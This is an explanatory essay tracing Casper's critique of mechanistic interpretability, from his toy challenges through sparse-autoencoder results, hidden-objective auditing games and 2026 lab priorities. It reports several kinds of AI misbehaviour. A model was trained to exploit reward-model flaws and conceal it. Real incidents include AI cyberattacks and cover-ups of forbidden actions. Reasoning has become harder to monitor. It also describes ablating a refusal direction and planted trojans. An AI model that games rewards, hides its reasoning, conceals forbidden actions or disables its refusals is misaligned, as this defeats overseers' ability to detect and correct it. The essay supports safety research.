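In his seventh post, Casper set two challenges himself so that the people explaining a network could not choose its task. He trained two small networks on labels produced by secret programs, and asked readers to recover the programs and explain the networks. He and Nanda offered to donate to charity for each solution. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second with some reservations, in about 24 working hours each, plus a few more days of tests and writing.

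The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's program assigned the classes by comparing each image with one particular picture of a "1". Images very similar to it or very different from it went into one class, and those in between went into the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that detect the "1", 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. Their reconstructed rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. When they tested their hypothesis with causal scrubbing, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

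In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and for causal scrubbing. However, he had published the picture of the "1" as a hint, which he came to regret. One person used it to find the labelling rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic work. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the picture too, although Casper was confident they would have succeeded without it. The explanation of the neurons still stands, but the challenge doesn't show that anyone needed to look at neurons to find the rule.

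The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Its labels came from an arbitrary program that used square roots, remainders and thresholds. The labels form irregular regions and stripes when plotted on a grid, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had more or less memorised these shapes. The network adds up stored values for the two numbers to get two scores, and assigns the pair to one of the classes only if both scores are high enough. Attention hardly mattered, since the network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly with the attention weights frozen at their averages, compared with 98.6% normally. Under causal scrubbing, it kept about 94% of its performance.

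They argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's program from this network, because the network had never learned it. They didn't regard this as a failure, since they wanted to know what the network does, not how its data was labelled. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He took it as evidence against the idea that networks contain neat hidden programs, and against the hope of learning new facts about the world by studying a network's insides. He expected attempts to explain large networks thoroughly to make little progress if networks mostly interpolate between training examples.

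Both sides have a point. If a network has memorised its data, a correct explanation should include that, and this one did. But such an explanation is less useful for predicting what the network does on unfamiliar inputs, where it may not follow a general rule. One small network, trained on a deliberately awkward program, can't show how much of a large language model works this way. Casper himself called both challenges completely toy.

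### Simple mechanisms and dangerous failures

Casper wanted future challenges to use realistic problems. A commenter objected that toy problems need few resources, are accessible, and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time and discard whatever doesn't scale. Wang and colleagues made a similar case by comparing their circuit to model organisms, simple species that biologists study to learn about others.

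IOI offers some support for this defence. The work on it directly inspired causal scrubbing, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then used on two networks they hadn't chosen. The task also became a standard test case, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark reuses it. But later work mostly took methods and warnings about methods from IOI. The explanation of IOI hasn't become a theory of how language models handle names, and researchers were still revising that explanation four years later.

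Casper's argument also assumes that dangerous failures will have complicated mechanisms, unlike anything in the toy work. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, complicates this assumption. They studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion weights, and found a single direction in each model's internal activity by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they erased that direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

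Arditi and colleagues switched off a model's refusals with a very simple edit, even though nobody could write a program that recognises every harmful request. A safety failure can therefore have a simple cause inside a large model, and Casper's premise is too strong as a general rule. But the result doesn't explain how a model decides that a request is harmful, which may be as complicated as he expected. Arditi and colleagues also knew which behaviour they were looking for and could produce as many examples of it as they liked, advantages that researchers looking for a hidden fault would lack.

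## Whether the research has been useful, and what Casper recommended

Erasing a model's refusal direction is a practical use of knowledge about its internals. In 2023 Casper complained that circuits research had produced almost nothing of this kind. He found it "a little bit disappointing" that work so central to AI safety had given engineers no competitive tools.

He asked readers to imagine hearing that circuits researchers had managed to do six things:

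- Reverse-engineer an image generator and repurpose it so that people can control what it draws.
- Find and ablate the neurons behind a network's biases and its weakness to adversarial inputs.
- Identify and name the categories of input on which networks tend to fail.
- Debug a model well enough to greatly reduce its errors in a high-stakes setting.
- Find hundreds of "copy/paste attacks", in which pasting one ordinary image into another makes a classifier go wrong.
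- Rediscover trojans that someone had planted in a network.

Casper expected readers to be impressed, but researchers using other methods had already done all six. The last two were his own work.

This is a good argument against valuing circuits research more highly because it is difficult, but a weaker one against studying internals, since ablating neurons also involves working inside a network. The comparison is also lopsided, because Casper could draw his six successes from thousands of papers and compared them with the output of a few small teams.

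Casper also thought that even the most thorough circuits papers had stopped too early. Once the researchers had explained a mechanism, they could have used the explanation to debug the network or plant a backdoor in it. He was more critical of Elhage and colleagues' work on a network whose neurons compete with one another. They had called the network more interpretable because people could more easily think up hypotheses about its neurons, but that doesn't show that the hypotheses were right or useful.

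### Two defences of the research

One defence of the research is that researchers first need to find out what is going on inside networks. Casper strongly agreed, but he did not think this should take up most of the effort. He wanted researchers doing exploratory work to explain how it could plausibly lead to practical methods. If their explanation depended on something nobody was working on, he suggested that someone start working on it.

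In a related discussion of *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* two years later, a commenter suggested that once a framework has enough applications, its elegance may be better evidence of broad usefulness than one more application would be. But the commenter thought a framework probably needs at least some applications first, because plenty of elegant mathematics has no use. That seems right, and it means that elegance couldn't be strong evidence that circuits research was useful until the first applications arrived.

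The other defence is that verification depends on understanding mechanisms. Casper replied that tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, regularly make networks behave in unexpected ways. An explanation that holds on ordinary inputs may fail on the altered ones. He added that researchers had long worked on formal guarantees for neural networks, and that their methods hadn't entered mainstream engineering either. This is a strong objection to guarantees, but an explanation can help someone find one fault even if it can't rule out others.

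In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, the sceptic wrote that existing work seemed very far from useful and failed to explain much of what models can do. A defender of the field agreed that it wasn't useful yet, but they disagreed about its prospects.

### What Casper wanted researchers to do instead

In the eleventh post of his series, Casper argued that researchers should build a toolbox rather than look for a single best method. He wanted tools that needed few resources, were easy to automate and had been proven on engineering tasks. He also wanted researchers to judge a tool by how much it improved safety relative to capabilities, since a method that speeds up AI development leaves less time for safety work.

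His first recommendation was to build benchmarks based on his tests of prediction, control and replacement, especially for language models, which existing benchmarks mostly left out. He thought looking for real faults in deployed systems was an even better test, because researchers can't choose a convenient fault in advance and a verified discovery is hard to dispute. Such discoveries might also interest regulators and lead to compulsory audits.

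Casper also thought researchers had neglected combinations of existing tools. He pointed to a 2017 paper by Hessel and colleagues, who greatly improved a method for training game-playing agents just by combining known tricks. He considered combining interpretability tools easy work that would suit newcomers.

His most distinctive proposal was latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. This doesn't help if nobody can produce the trigger. Casper's example was a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has factored. But a good deal of the network is probably devoted to the misbehaviour itself, so developers could disturb the model's internal activations until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance.

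He suggested trying this on a harmless stand-in for deception. A language model can produce many ordinary phrases that never appeared in its training text. Researchers could pick some of these phrases and train the model never to say them, even when its activations are disturbed.

Latent adversarial training explains nothing about the network, so it fits Casper's view that an engineer needn't care whether a method counts as interpretability. In October 2024, he reported that Yu and colleagues had used Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction for adversarial training but hadn't outperformed a version of latent adversarial training that he had helped develop.

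### The trojan benchmark

Casper had already built a benchmark of the kind he was asking for. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face, four to a visual style, such as jaguar fur, and four to an ordinary object, such as a fork. The network might classify any photograph containing a fork as a cicada.

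The team then tested nine methods that generate images meant to reveal a trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the right trigger from eight choices. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 49% of the time with the best method and slightly more often when they saw the images from all nine, though that improvement could have been due to chance. No method worked on the style trojans.

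Images of what activates individual neurons deep inside the network helped people less than images of what activates the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggested that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that looking at them one by one turns up distracting features. But none of the nine methods was a circuit analysis, so we can't tell from the benchmark how well one would have done. The team also warned that trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, because networks learn them unusually strongly.

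A public competition produced better results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team beat the 49% record. Contestants also had to find four secret trojans, and two of the five entries found all of them. Both of these entries compared the poisoned network with a clean one, which made the task easier, but someone looking for a hidden fault in a new language model may have no clean copy. Style trojans remained very hard to find.

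### Casper's forecasts about Anthropic

By 2024, much of the field's attention had moved from circuits to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers hoped each feature would have one meaning, which would get around the problem of superposition.

On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next SAE paper. He gave probabilities of 99%, 95% and 80% to the easier achievements:

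- showing features that look coherent to a person
- editing the model through conveniently chosen features
- giving a selected demonstration of some useful type of task

The other seven got between 5% and 25%. They included removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as existing methods, detecting unusual inputs, and fixing a fault that didn't appear in the SAE's training data.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), came out on 21 May. Casper judged that it had done the first three things and none of the others. His scoring rule gave a paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had assigned to that thing. The total is therefore the number of things the paper did minus the sum of his probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

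Casper concluded that the paper had "underperformed" his expectations, but the score is poor evidence for that. The shortfall was less than one achievement, which could easily be chance, and in all ten forecasts he gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The more serious finding is that Anthropic hadn't compared its edits with any other method of changing a model. Casper wanted researchers to choose a set of edits in advance, attempt them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of standard methods.

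Casper even wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did. He thought the company's publicity encouraged people to believe the problem was nearly solved, and mentioned a policy memo stating that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box nature of AI.

Eight months earlier, Anthropic had shown that SAEs worked on a one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that a major concern at the time was whether the method would scale. They addressed this concern by extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. They also said that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations.

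Several commenters thought Casper had been too harsh. One pointed out that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. Others blamed the memo on a16z, the investment firm behind it, since Anthropic had never said that interpretability was solved. Casper called these points "basically fair", though he still thought claims like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed to the misconception. The commenters seem right about the memo. The defence of the scaling experiment is also reasonable, but it only shows that the work was worth doing, and Casper had already called it brilliant.

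A year later, the prediction site Manifold settled as "no" a question on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten things by late May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Eight was a high bar, so the result is little evidence of how many they did achieve.

### Five tiers of rigour

In October 2024 Casper proposed a scale for judging interpretability research:

1. Pontification: researchers look at their results and assert an interpretation.
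2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: they do something useful, but on a convenient example.
4. Useful engineering: they do a useful task better than other machine learning methods can, or do something those methods can't.
5. Net safety benefit: the tool also helps safety more than it helps people build more capable AI.

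He placed Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal in the third tier, along with "Golden Gate Claude", a chatbot that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up one SAE feature. He thought one project had barely reached the fourth. In it, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the internals of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to skilled players. He thought nothing had reached the fifth.

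Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, had suggested another candidate for the fourth tier. Representation fine-tuning adapts a model by training small edits to its internal activity, an idea that came from experiments in swapping activations between runs. Casper found the point useful but wasn't persuaded, because the method came more from the general idea than from any particular discovery about a mechanism. His standard is reasonable for judging whether explanations of particular mechanisms are useful, but it seems too strict for judging whether the research has been useful, since inspiring a good method is a benefit.

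Casper was fairly optimistic at this point. A prediction market gave a 63% chance that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and he thought that was too low. He also made eight forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with probabilities that added up to 1.65. A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that his team would probably publish any one of these results separately, and advised Casper to forecast by date instead. Casper stood by his numbers but promised not to complain much if a paper did one thing really well.

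### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

His optimism about SAEs soon looked premature. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that SAEs did worse than simple linear probes on the model's ordinary activations at detecting harmful requests, including types of prompt missing from the training data. Nanda later said that, in his team's experience, SAEs were "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses nobody expected, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate.

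Other groups got similar results. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) cites two large evaluations, one of detecting concepts and one of steering models, in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines. Like Nanda, it recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. Half of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well methods find where a model represents a quantity it needs for a task, and SAE features were no better for this than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations. The other half tests how well methods find circuits, which doesn't show whether the circuits are useful.

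There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that an SAE always loses some information because it has to describe each activation with only a few features. Even if an SAE lost nothing, its description might not be the only possible one, so the features it lists may not be the ones the model uses.

These results count against SAEs more than against studying a model's internals, because probes and steering vectors also use its activations. But researchers were using probes long before the circuits programme, and a probe can detect a concept without showing how the model computes it. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one commenter argued that some of the evidence should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. That argument applies most clearly where the winning baseline doesn't use the model's internals.

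The results helped change the team's priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and others announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where their skills gave them an advantage. The wider field also became less attached to any one method. Casper had recommended a toolbox of methods in 2023, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) describes researchers giving up on "One True Technique" after SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks like lie detection.

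### Looking for a hidden objective

The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from tasks in which researchers aren't told what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes one such task. One group at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

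Three teams found it using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

This game is much closer to what Casper had asked for than a selected demonstration is. Nanda called such games one of the best ways so far to test techniques. Four days after the paper appeared, Casper published a post titled *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. But all three successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, so the game can't show how much the SAEs contributed. Looking at the data, which is how Bob solved the problem in Casper's parable, might have worked here too.

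Later work compared the tools more clearly. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model so that others could test their methods on it. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team gave an AI agent a new tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language, and had it investigate the model from the original game. Agents with the tool found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools. They could succeed without the training data, which Bob's approach required. This is probably the clearest case so far of a tool for examining a model's internals proving useful, although Anthropic had planted the fault and knew what a correct answer looked like.

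AuditBench (2026) covers many more cases, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours the model doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can measure how much each set helps. Some tools inspect the model's internals, while others only vary the prompts or the way the model generates its answers. The internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with the others. By Casper's standard, interpretability fell short on this benchmark, although it succeeded in the newer results on the original game.

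The internal tools that contributed to these successes gave investigators clues about what a model represented, which they could then follow up by other means. None of the successes depended on tracing a circuit from input to output.

### What the laboratories wanted by late 2026

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues repeated much of Casper's diagnosis. They argued that the field lacked suitable evaluation criteria more than it lacked methods, and that researchers should judge interpretability by whether its findings lead to action.

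Anthropic's priorities have moved in the same direction. In 2025 Amodei still described the goal as something like an extremely precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's workings, and he thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted away from breaking models down completely into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

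Lindsey gives two reasons relevant to Casper's demand for competitive tools. The first is that methods that don't examine a model's internals may be getting less effective. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, tools that read activations could become competitive even without improving.

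The second reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's team has helped investigate several of these to work out what the model was "thinking" and what led it to act. This is close to the work on deployed systems that Casper recommended in 2023, since the investigators didn't plant the faults. It also makes success harder to measure, because there is no known correct explanation to check the findings against.
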